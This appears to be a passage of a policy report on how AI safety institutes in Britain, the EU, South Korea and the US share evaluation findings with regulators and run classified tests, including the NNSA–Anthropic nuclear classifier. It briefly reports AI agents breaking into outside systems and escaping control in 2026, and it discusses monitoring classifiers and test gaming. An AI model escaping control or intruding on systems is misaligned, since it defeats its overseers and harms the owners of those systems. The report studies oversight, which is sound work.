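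The effect on candour depends on how well developers can predict referrals. In the earlier example, a developer disclosed voluntarily only if it put the chance of a finding reaching an enforcer below 20%. Suppose it has ten findings, one of them serious, with the same gains and losses from disclosing each. Under a duty with a clear threshold, it would disclose the nine minor findings and hide the serious one. Under discretion, it would disclose all ten if it guessed that the institute referred 10% of findings, and none if it guessed 30%. Discretion can therefore produce the most candour or the least, depending on the institute's reputation for referring findings. A duty with a vague threshold has a similar problem, because the developer cannot tell which findings are safe to share.

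Another reason to prefer a duty in the hard case is that the law already required the developer to report the incident, so a firewall would help the company keep secret something the regulator was entitled to know. Most technical conversations would stay confidential if the duty covered only incidents developers must report anyway and gave the company a short time to report first. Some companies would still become more careful about what testers can see, but the duty seems worth that drawback where a reporting law exists and the regulator can act on a report. Where either is missing, a referral achieves much less, and the case for discretion or a firewall is stronger.

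### Britain

UK AISI shares its findings with regulators largely at its own discretion. The command paper that set it up, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), describes its information-sharing channels as voluntary and subject to privacy and data law. The paper says the institute will "appropriately share its findings" with regulators, among others. It also suggests that the institute could act as a trusted intermediary and help set up a process for companies to disclose information to public safety bodies, where regulators do not already provide one.

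The bigger difficulty in Britain is that regulators have little power to act on a referral. Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that government policy is to regulate most AI at the point of use, through existing sector regulators, while UK AISI gathers evidence for government decisions (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to stop the release of dangerous ones, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. If UK AISI told a sector regulator about a dangerous unreleased model, the regulator could contact the company but could not block the launch.

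Regulators also have direct contact with developers. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, said it had regular supervisory contact with both companies and was monitoring developments, according to ITPro's *Reports*. When personal data is breached, that contact may matter more than anything UK AISI could pass on.

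UK AISI's most visible advice has gone to ministers. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, quoted its assessment to a committee of MPs. The institute believed, without being certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)). Burnham also asked UK AISI to publish the letter in which it had briefed him. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the institute will also publish details of new international standards for the G20 to discuss. Advice to ministers can lead to legislation, but it is poorly suited to handling one developer's unreported incident.

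Successive governments have talked about giving these arrangements a legal basis. In January 2025 the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation, promised a consultation on binding rules for the most powerful models, and said it would put UK AISI on a statutory footing (Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025)). By September 2026 no such bill had appeared (Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*). A backbench MP had introduced a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, but backbench bills rarely become law without government support.

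The cyber bill has partly filled the gap. DSIT first proposed the bill, but that department no longer exists, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport has taken the bill over (Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*). The bill would require regulated organisations to send a first notice of a serious cyber incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. The notices would go to the regulators and, at the same time, to the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cybersecurity, so nobody would have to decide whether to refer an incident to the Centre. Baroness Harding proposed something similar for AI in the summer. Her amendment would have let UK AISI, as well as the data regulator, ask digital service providers for follow-up reports.

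On 12 October Narayan announced that the government would amend the bill to deal with AI incidents and near misses, and that UK AISI, the cyber centre and the department would jointly plan how to contain incidents involving AI agents (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the plans included no new regulatory powers, no timetable and no obligations on developers. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports her warning that incident reporting might cover only the victims, the operators of essential services.

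The government tabled an AI amendment a week later. Telecompaper describes it as a way to understand how AI cyber incidents occur and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026) argues in an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, that it gives ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Both may be right, since ministers could start with modest regulations under a broad power. The bill is not yet law; the Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and it returns to the Lords on 7 December (Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026)).

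In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for a full AI Safety and Security Bill and a new regulator separate from UK AISI. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result, with powers to pause training and prohibit deployment (Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*). The Tony Blair Institute would also have UK AISI support outside assessors who check developers' safety practices. A bill on the committee's lines would make the choice of referral rule urgent, because Britain would then have a regulator able to act on UK AISI's findings.

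### The European Union and South Korea

The EU AI Office employs both evaluators and enforcers, so a finding needs no outside referral. Its important channels are with experts and national authorities. The AI Act's scientific panel, a group of experts independent of AI developers, can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Article 90 requires the panel to give its reasons and describe the relevant facts. The panel decides whether to send an alert, and the Commission decides how to respond.

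Article 75 gives national regulators a stronger gateway. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the underlying general-purpose model, it can send the Office a reasoned request. The Office must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days, and the authority must keep it confidential. The authority therefore does not have to obtain the information from the developer, which may be on another continent.

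South Korea's AI safety institute is formally separate from the enforcer, but both answer to the same minister. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister run an institute that analyses risks, develops evaluation methods and standards, and supports the Act's safety requirements. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks and report the results to the minister, who can also investigate suspected violations and order a company to correct them. A developer that confides in the institute would therefore be wise to assume the ministry may learn of it. Credibly keeping such information from the ministry would require explicit legal protection, because staff can easily pass informal advice up the hierarchy.

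### The United States

The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 says that regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI systems. It also asks CAISI to publish guidance that helps agencies run their own evaluations, and to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods. These measures spread evaluation methods but do not require CAISI to report a developer to anyone, and the word "explore" does not oblige regulators to act.

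States have meanwhile set up direct reporting from developers to state offices. Under SB 53, large developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for violations. From 2027 the emergency office will publish annual reports that combine and anonymise the incidents (Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025)). As in the aviation scheme, one office collects reports and another punishes, but developers get no immunity for reporting. The emergency office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but it must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

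The law's threshold has turned out to be high. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that after the agents' escapes that summer, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to a range of loss-of-control incidents. In a report published on 18 November, the agencies recommended widening incident reporting, requiring independent testing throughout training and deployment, and letting the state order an emergency shutdown (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). Rob Reich, a former senior adviser to the American institute, was one of the report's expert advisers. An institute's knowledge can thus reach a state government through its former advisers, even without a formal channel.

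New York and Illinois have similar laws. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and places its oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, an established regulator.

Under these laws, CAISI could face the hard case in practice. If its testers found a critical incident that a developer had failed to report to California, SB 53 would not oblige them to tell the state. The law requires the emergency office to accept reports from the public, but federal secrecy law and CAISI's agreement with the developer would still bind the testers. Congress would have to create a gateway from CAISI to state offices, or developers would have to consent to one.

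### The cost of testing twice

If an institute's findings do not reach regulators, each body has to test the model itself. The developer must then give several teams access, computing power and engineers' time in the few weeks before a launch. The teams may also reach different conclusions because one had a version with weaker safeguards or tried harder to bypass them, and the developer can cite whichever result is more flattering.

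Britain's cyber regime covers 12 sectors, which suggests how much testing regulators could duplicate. As an invented example, suppose that testing a model's general capabilities takes 10 units of work and testing its use in one sector takes 2. If 12 regulators each did both, the total would be 144 units. If UK AISI ran the general tests once and each regulator tested only its own sector, the total would be 34. The saving will be large whenever general testing takes most of the work, as it often does for frontier models. Avoiding duplication was one of UK AISI's stated aims from the beginning. However, the business committee heard in 2026 that reporting arrangements remained fragmented, and the government has so far rejected Lord Birt's proposal for a single cyber regulator.

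California's new audit laws could create a similar problem. SB 813, signed in September 2026, sets up a framework for independent organisations to audit AI models, and a companion law creates a register of auditors (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). These auditors may repeat tests that CAISI has already run unless developers agree to share CAISI's results with them.

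Some repetition of tests is worthwhile. If all 12 British regulators relied on one UK AISI test that missed a dangerous capability, they would all miss it too. A regulator can guard against this by having its own staff repeat a sample of the institute's tests, but it needs to know which tests the institute ran, on which version of the model and with what safeguards in place.

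## Classified and confidential information, and what an evaluator needs

A regulator that wants to repeat one of an institute's tests needs the questions, the expected answers and the same version of the model. The questions may contain government secrets, the model belongs to its developer, and the answers may be dangerous even if no law makes them secret. Whether the institute can share each item depends on who controls it.

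### Four kinds of secret

| Kind of information | Who decides its status | What protects it | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified information | Officials with authority to classify | In the United States, mainly an executive order backed by criminal law; in Britain, government policy and the Official Secrets Acts | People with a clearance and a need to know |
| Restricted nuclear information | In the United States, Congress, which defined it by statute; officials can declassify it | Atomic Energy Act | People with a clearance that covers nuclear data and a need to know |
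| Commercially confidential information | The company that owns it | Contracts and trade-secret law | Anyone the company agrees to |
| Dangerous unclassified knowledge | Whoever holds it | Often only the holder's judgement, sometimes a contract or export controls | Anyone the holder chooses to tell |

American officials mark classified information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much its disclosure could damage national security. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that their authority comes from executive orders, agency rules and statutes. The government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. If a company discovers on its own that its model has a dangerous ability, the discovery is usually not classified, even if it alarms officials.

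Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Information about their design is "born secret": the Atomic Energy Act restricts it from the moment it exists, even if no official has marked it. Read literally, the Act also covers ideas that private people work out from public sources. American courts have never settled whether the government can enforce it that far. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. AI raises the question again, because a model trained entirely on public text could produce an answer that counts as restricted data. A tester who saved that answer on an ordinary laptop might be breaking the law.

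Commercially confidential information includes an unreleased model's abilities, launch date and weights (the numbers learned in training that are needed to run the model). UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the institute handles such material. Each testing group has a named list of members, who see only what they need for their work. Staff use a code name for each major company and another for each pre-deployment test. These practices closely resemble those for classified information, but the company can lift the secrecy whenever it likes.

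Dangerous unclassified knowledge has no formal status. Institutes and developers both accumulate a good deal of it, including methods for bypassing models' safeguards. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, both companies and Google had already paused such research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive cryptographic work and give the agency a first look at significant findings.

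Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained about having to base security decisions on "whisper networks". Buterin had a point, because classified information at least has an official who answers for it and rules for reviewing and releasing it. Here the secrecy is informal, and people who depend on the affected cryptography cannot find out what the companies and the agency are withholding, or for how long.

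### Clearance and derived classification

Before someone gets a security clearance, investigators check their background, usually including finances, criminal record and foreign contacts. American agencies judge applicants against common guidelines, keep vetting them afterwards and monitor what users do on classified networks, according to *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026).

A clearance makes someone eligible to see secrets up to a certain level, but they can see a particular secret only if they need it for their work. A cyber tester with the highest clearance would normally have no access to nuclear weapon designs. People work with the most sensitive material in secure rooms, on computers with no internet connection, and leave their phones outside.

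Anyone who quotes, paraphrases or summarises classified information in a new document must also give that document the same marking. Americans call this derivative classification. It requires judgement, and *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (2026) gives it as an example of a task where an AI system working for the defence department could accidentally disclose secrets.

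A test question based on a classified report is therefore classified, and so are the marking guide and any transcript that reveals the same facts. Even a test made from public material can have classified results. Suppose testers write 20 questions from published sources, and specialists use classified knowledge to judge 14 of the model's answers correct. The questions and answers may be public, but the list of correct answers is secret because it shows which published claims to believe. An official might approve the release of the total, 14 out of 20, but that figure would be little help to a developer trying to fix the model.

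### Whether testing needs secret knowledge

When the British government founded UK AISI in 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security", because evaluators need very sensitive knowledge. After about a year of testing, UK AISI made the narrower claim that working out how a model's abilities could lead to harm often requires highly sensitive information about specific paths to harm and the people who might follow them.

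Evaluators have to choose a threat, write questions or tasks, grade the answers, and judge what the results would mean in the real world. Secret knowledge helps with some of these jobs much more than others, and how much it helps with each differs between fields.

**Cybersecurity.** Evaluators can mostly write and grade tests using public material. In a common exercise, testers hide a piece of text, called a flag, in a target computer system and ask the model to find it. A computer can grade the result by checking whether the model found the flag. Classified intelligence is more useful for choosing which threats to test for, since spy agencies know which systems foreign governments are trying to enter and how.

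A government can also offer test systems that nobody else has. In 2026 Anthropic and American intelligence agencies tested the company's Mythos model on highly sensitive government systems. An official quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*, an Associated Press report, said Mythos identified vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, had told a Senate hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The two accounts imply different levels of danger, and the public cannot check either. Outsiders could still judge the model from their own work. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, many of whom regularly used other models for security audits, wrote that Mythos was good at finding and exploiting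 flaws but not uniquely so.

Cryptography depends more on secret knowledge. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI of much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Any good mathematician can check a result like this, but to judge how dangerous it is, an evaluator has to know which important systems still use the weakened method and how close foreign code-breakers are to the same discovery. The NSA is far more likely than a civilian institute to know both.

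**Biology.** Biological testing requires expertise that is scarce but mostly not secret. Much of the relevant science is published in journals, and biologists can write the questions and grade the answers without access to intelligence. To test whether a model lets people do something they otherwise could not, UK AISI compares people using the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. It has to choose tasks that are harmless but still informative. Intelligence can help evaluators decide whose abilities the test participants should match. For example, if agencies know that a hostile group already employs trained biologists, a test of how much a model helps beginners would miss that threat.

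In chemistry, a private company, Scale AI, has already built a test with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both beneficial and harmful uses. The government chose the subject, experts assembled the questions, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. Scale AI then tested about 30 frontier models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

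Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them, deliberately or by accident. This secrecy keeps the test valid and would be necessary even if the questions were harmless. DualChem can't establish how close a model with 67% accuracy comes to helping someone make a weapon. Specialists who know the history of secret weapons programmes could say more about which correct answers matter.

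**Nuclear weapons.** The British government's claim is strongest here. The threat is public knowledge, but secret information helps with almost every later step. An outside grader can check whether an answer agrees with the published literature, but not whether the literature is right, and so could mark a correct answer as wrong or be alarmed by a model that repeats a well-known mistake. A detailed question may also be classified, in which case a civilian team could not write it down, let alone send it to a developer.

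Outside the nuclear field, evaluators can do a lot with open material, such as testing whether a model refuses obviously harmful requests and how easily users can persuade it to comply. Open tests are also easier to correct than classified ones, which very few people can check for mistakes.

It is harder to know whether an open test measures the right thing. Testing a dangerous ability directly could be dangerous, so evaluators often use a proxy, a safer task that should require similar skills. UK AISI stresses that evaluators must validate proxies carefully with experts in the field. This is a good use for classified knowledge. A few cleared specialists could choose the proxies and check them from time to time, while a larger team without clearances ran them on every new model. The specialists might be unable to tell their colleagues why they rejected a task, but this arrangement would make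 better use of scarce cleared staff than treating all national security testing as secret.

### A nuclear evaluation step by step

In April 2024, specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began a classified evaluation of whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed no one had used a frontier model in a top secret environment before. The company did not disclose the results.

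After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators for distinguishing worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could see. This let NNSA share a practical lesson from its tests without revealing the underlying secrets.

Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. To test it, Anthropic and NNSA needed conversations whose correct labels they already knew. Anthropic could not share its users' conversations and NNSA could not share classified material, so Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated artificial ones, more than 300 in all according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them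 through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

The company announced the results on 21 August 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025). The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged no harmless ones, so 96.2% of its labels were correct.

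We can also use these percentages to estimate how many of the prompts were harmful. There were no false alarms, so every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. These errors made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2). In a test of 300 prompts, about 219 would have been harmful and 81 harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

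A perfect record on 81 harmless prompts is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a one-in-twelve chance of getting all 81 right. Small error rates matter because almost all real conversations are harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 in every million conversations are harmful and that the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. If it caught about 95 of the harmful conversations, it would also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

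The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a portion of real conversations. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic corrected these errors with a second system that summarises several flagged conversations together, which gives it more context. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

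The table shows what each party could see. The published accounts include no role for the American institute, so the last column shows what a civilian institute without cleared staff could have seen under the same restrictions.

| Material | Anthropic | NNSA | Civilian institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Yes | Yes, in a secure environment | By agreement with Anthropic |
| Classified knowledge behind NNSA's judgements | No | Yes | No |
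| List of indicators | Yes | Yes | Only if NNSA and Anthropic agreed |
| Artificial prompts and their labels | Yes | Yes | Only if NNSA and Anthropic agreed |
| Users' conversations | Yes | No | No |

The American institute could get some of this expertise through its national security taskforce. The taskforce's first members in November 2024 included the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of the department's national laboratories, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. A taskforce like this lets a civilian institute ask a nuclear specialist whether a proposed test makes sense, even if the specialist cannot explain the answer.

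Anthropic's figures measure how well the classifier recognises a certain kind of conversation. The tests were originally meant to find out how much Claude could help someone build a weapon, and the figures do not measure that. NNSA presumably has a view on it, but the public has no way of knowing what that view is.

### Practical obstacles

A high-level security clearance commonly takes months, while UK AISI's quickest tests took one to two weeks from start to report and its most thorough took several weeks. If an institute needs a particular specialist to test an unreleased model, it usually cannot clear one in time. It therefore has to build a pool of cleared staff before it knows exactly which skills it will need.

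Some staff can't get a clearance however long they wait. The United States ordinarily grants clearances only to its own citizens, and Britain usually expects applicants to have lived there for several years. AI researchers come from many countries, so an institute that required a clearance for all its testing would lose many of the people it most wants to hire. Developers employ and serve foreigners too. NDTV reported that Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all its customers to comply with the June 2026 restrictions on foreigners' use of the models.

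Moving a model into a secure network can change what the evaluators are testing. Intelligence agencies typically run models on servers with no connection to the public internet, according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. A model that normally searches the web may perform worse there. Anthropic's public model might reject documents with classified markings, so the company supplies agencies with an adapted version, which differs slightly from the public one. Many agencies also build their own software around the models, which often leaves the agencies far behind the latest public versions.

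Developers have their own worries about the move. It creates another copy of an unreleased model that someone could steal, and the developer has to trust a network it cannot inspect. If the model breaks down after testers have entered classified prompts, the logs may be classified too, so the developer's engineers cannot simply take them away to find the fault.

The developer may also be unable to see the test its model failed. UK AISI wrote that it was still working out how to tell developers about findings that might relate to national security. Evaluators also have their own reason to withhold tests, because a developer that had the questions could train its model to pass. UK AISI therefore wants guarantees that companies will not log its questions. A developer can seek clearances for a few engineers, but those engineers could not tell uncleared colleagues exactly what to fix. NNSA's list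 of indicators was a better solution, though it depended on the agency finding a lesson it could safely share.

Technology can solve part of the problem. UK AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined ran a trial biology test in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides what it is processing even from the machine's operator. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how Anthropic supplied the model and UK AISI supplied the questions and answers. The enclave produced certificates proving that it had run only code both sides had approved. UK AISI could not copy the model, and Anthropic could not read the questions. Once everything was in place, the evaluation took less than two hours.

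Running the largest models this way would take more work. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI began working with OpenMined in March 2026 on ways to evaluate models while keeping data confidential. Even a perfected enclave would not help a developer understand why its model had failed. Security officials would also have to approve the hardware before anyone put classified questions on it.

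### Classified testing in the American agreements of 2026

According to CAISI's announcement, the May 2026 agreements with developers "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments", but the official wording establishes only that such testing is possible. CAISI did not announce how often tests would happen, who would run them or what developers would learn from them. NIST gives CAISI the lead on unclassified evaluations, so cleared staff from other agencies probably do much of the classified work. White House officials had CAISI take down the announcement while the government prepared an executive order on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

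That order, which President Trump signed on 2 June, is more specific about cyber testing. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order also requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and against theft or misuse by insiders, which addresses some of the developers' worries about handing over a model.

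A developer could still have its model designated under a threshold it is not allowed to see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and suitable staff, act as independent assessors. They could give a second opinion on a classified test without making the test public, but the developer still could not read the assessors' questions and would have to trust them.

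## Where an institute stands in relation to security agencies

Someone with a clearance has to write the questions for a classified test, run the model and decide what the developer may be told. That person could work for the institute, for another agency that cooperates with it, or for a security agency that tests models for its own purposes. The choice affects which secrets the evaluators can use, who will work for them and who will believe their results.

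### Four placements

Security agencies include intelligence services, military and nuclear laboratories, and the bodies that make and break codes. An institute can relate to them in four ways.

| Placement | Who runs classified tests | Who controls the results | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian institute with some cleared staff | The institute's cleared staff | The institute, except for secrets that belong to other agencies | UK AISI |
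| Civilian institute that convenes a joint task force | Specialists from the member agencies, with the institute | Each agency controls its own secrets | CAISI's TRAINS taskforce |
| Division of labour | A security agency | The security agency | American cyber testing since June 2026 |
| Institute inside the security apparatus | The institute | The security organisation above it | France's INESIA, in part |

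An institute with a few cleared specialists can put a precise question to a security agency and understand the answer. It can still publish most of its work and hire foreigners for most of its posts. Foreign partners and developers still deal with a civilian body, although they may wonder how much the cleared staff pass on to the agencies. The institute knows less than the agencies because clearance doesn't give its staff access to everything the agencies hold. The arrangement is also fragile, because if the institute has three cleared cyber testers and one leaves, vetting a replacement may take months.

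A joint task force gives the institute a wider range of expertise than it could afford to employ. A nuclear laboratory can lend a weapons scientist for a week, and a health agency can lend a virologist. But the institute usually can't give orders to the other agencies, which may recall their staff when work at home picks up. The institute can still publish unclassified work and recruit freely. Developers and foreign governments have more reason to be cautious about sharing information than they would with a purely civilian team, because intelligence officers may be present when the institute discusses it.

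Under a division of labour, the security agency can start testing without first getting permission to share its secrets with another body. The civilian institute keeps its openness and its foreign staff, but it may accidentally mislead the public. Suppose its open tests show that a model completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks, while the agency's secret tests show that the model can break into a particular kind of power-station controller. The institute's report would be accurate but much too reassuring. To prevent this, the agency has to warn the institute, and the institute has to be able to act on a warning it can't explain.

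An institute inside the security apparatus has the fastest access to classified information, but this placement also has the greatest drawbacks. Many AI researchers could not join, and officials used to secrecy would decide what it published. A foreign developer might see a request to test its model as an attempt at espionage.

The institute and its parent organisation might also want different things from the test. When a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, users are safer if the manufacturer fixes it, but an agency that spies through such flaws may prefer to keep it secret. Britain and the United States have formal procedures for deciding which flaws to disclose, and their intelligence agencies take part. An institute that belonged to such an agency would keep finding flaws that its colleagues could use. The same conflict arises under a division of labour if a spy agency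 runs the classified tests.

### The American division of tasks in 2024 and 2025

The United States first combined a division of labour with a joint task force. Under the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which President Biden issued that October, the American institute led voluntary, unclassified testing before release. This testing covered cyber-attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models' ability to act on their own. The Energy Department led on nuclear risks. The NSA had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of whether models could help with cyber-attacks. Agencies had to judge for themselves whether a model was suitable for their national security work, so the institute was not testing products for government purchase.

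Two rules connected the institute to the classified work. Agencies that tested models had to share their results with the institute within 30 days of finishing, subject to the usual protections for secrets. If the institute or another agency found that a model could seriously endanger the public, the institute would be the main channel for telling the developer and recommending a remedy. The company would then hear one message from the government, through people it already knew.

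The deadlines were long compared with a product launch. The Energy Department could take 30 days to run its initial nuclear tests and another 30 to share the results, so the institute might not learn of a problem until 60 days after the department received the model.

The memorandum also called for a plan for classified tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, with safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development. A foreign government could reasonably be alarmed to learn that a military laboratory was measuring how well a model helps make a pathogen, and secrecy would make the laboratory's explanation harder to believe.

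The institute chairs the joint task force it set up that November, called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST lists the NSA, the nuclear laboratories, the defence department's AI office, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institutes of Health among the founding members. They share specialists and equipment, develop tests and assess risks together. TRAINS covers weapons of mass destruction, conventional military capabilities and critical infrastructure, most of which a standards agency would struggle to assess alone. Its growth since then suggests that agencies saw some value in joining, though an agency can join without sending many people.

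The Trump administration kept much of this arrangement when it reorganised the institute as CAISI in June 2025. Under the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI still led unclassified evaluations and remained industry's main contact for testing. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The examples no longer included the ability of models to act on their own, which the 2024 memorandum had listed. The statement did not name a leader for classified tests, but the 2024 memorandum did, and it remained in force for another year.

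CAISI had few resources for such a broad role. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) that CAISI lacked the staff and computing power of the big technology companies. This made help from other agencies more valuable to CAISI, and their work harder for it to check.

### Executive Order 14409

In May 2026 President Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI testing within hours of its planned announcement. He said he disliked parts of it and feared it could hurt American companies competing with China. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* describes the draft as a voluntary scheme in which the government could study new models for 90 days before their public release. The NSA would have run classified evaluations, and NIST and other agencies would have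 helped define which models the scheme covered.

Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build the classified cyber benchmark, set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and design the voluntary framework with developers.

NIST has a small role. The lead agencies had to consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, while designing the benchmark and the framework. The director of the NSA then makes the determination after consulting two White House officials, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the defence department. NIST is not among those the NSA director must consult, and the order's text in the Federal Register does not mention CAISI.

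The wording leaves some doubt about what the NSA's director determines. Because the phrase follows a sentence about setting the threshold, it could mean only that the director sets the threshold, leaving open who applies it to each model. Elsewhere in the order, developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model qualifies. Most commentators read the order more broadly, to mean that the director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it.

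Besides giving the government early access to a covered model, developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered. They can also work with the government to choose which trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, will receive a covered model early.

The government's period of up to 30 days ends when these partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 July and to everyone else on 30 August. The government could have it from 1 June, 90 days before the public release, which is as early as the May draft would have allowed. If the developer instead released the model to partners and the public on the same day, the government would have it for at most 30 days before the public release.

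The order also rules out using section 3 to create a compulsory licence or permit for new models. A developer may refuse to take part, and the designation itself carries no legal penalty. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that this could leave gaps if major developers decline or the agencies define covered models too narrowly. It adds that 30 days may be too short to find every serious risk.

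### From the order to the August framework

On 5 June Trump issued a companion memorandum, NSPM-11, about the use of AI in defence and intelligence. It replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum, as Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) explains, and put much more weight on adopting AI quickly. The change also ended the old memorandum's requirement that other agencies share their test results with the institute within 30 days.

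The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is not addressed to the commerce secretary, although Biden had included that post. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times noted that the new memorandum's section on AI threats names security officials but not CAISI. Some officials complained that the administration was creating a new group to do work CAISI already did. The report also describes a struggle over who should test models, in which the national cyber director and the treasury secretary pressed for a larger security role.

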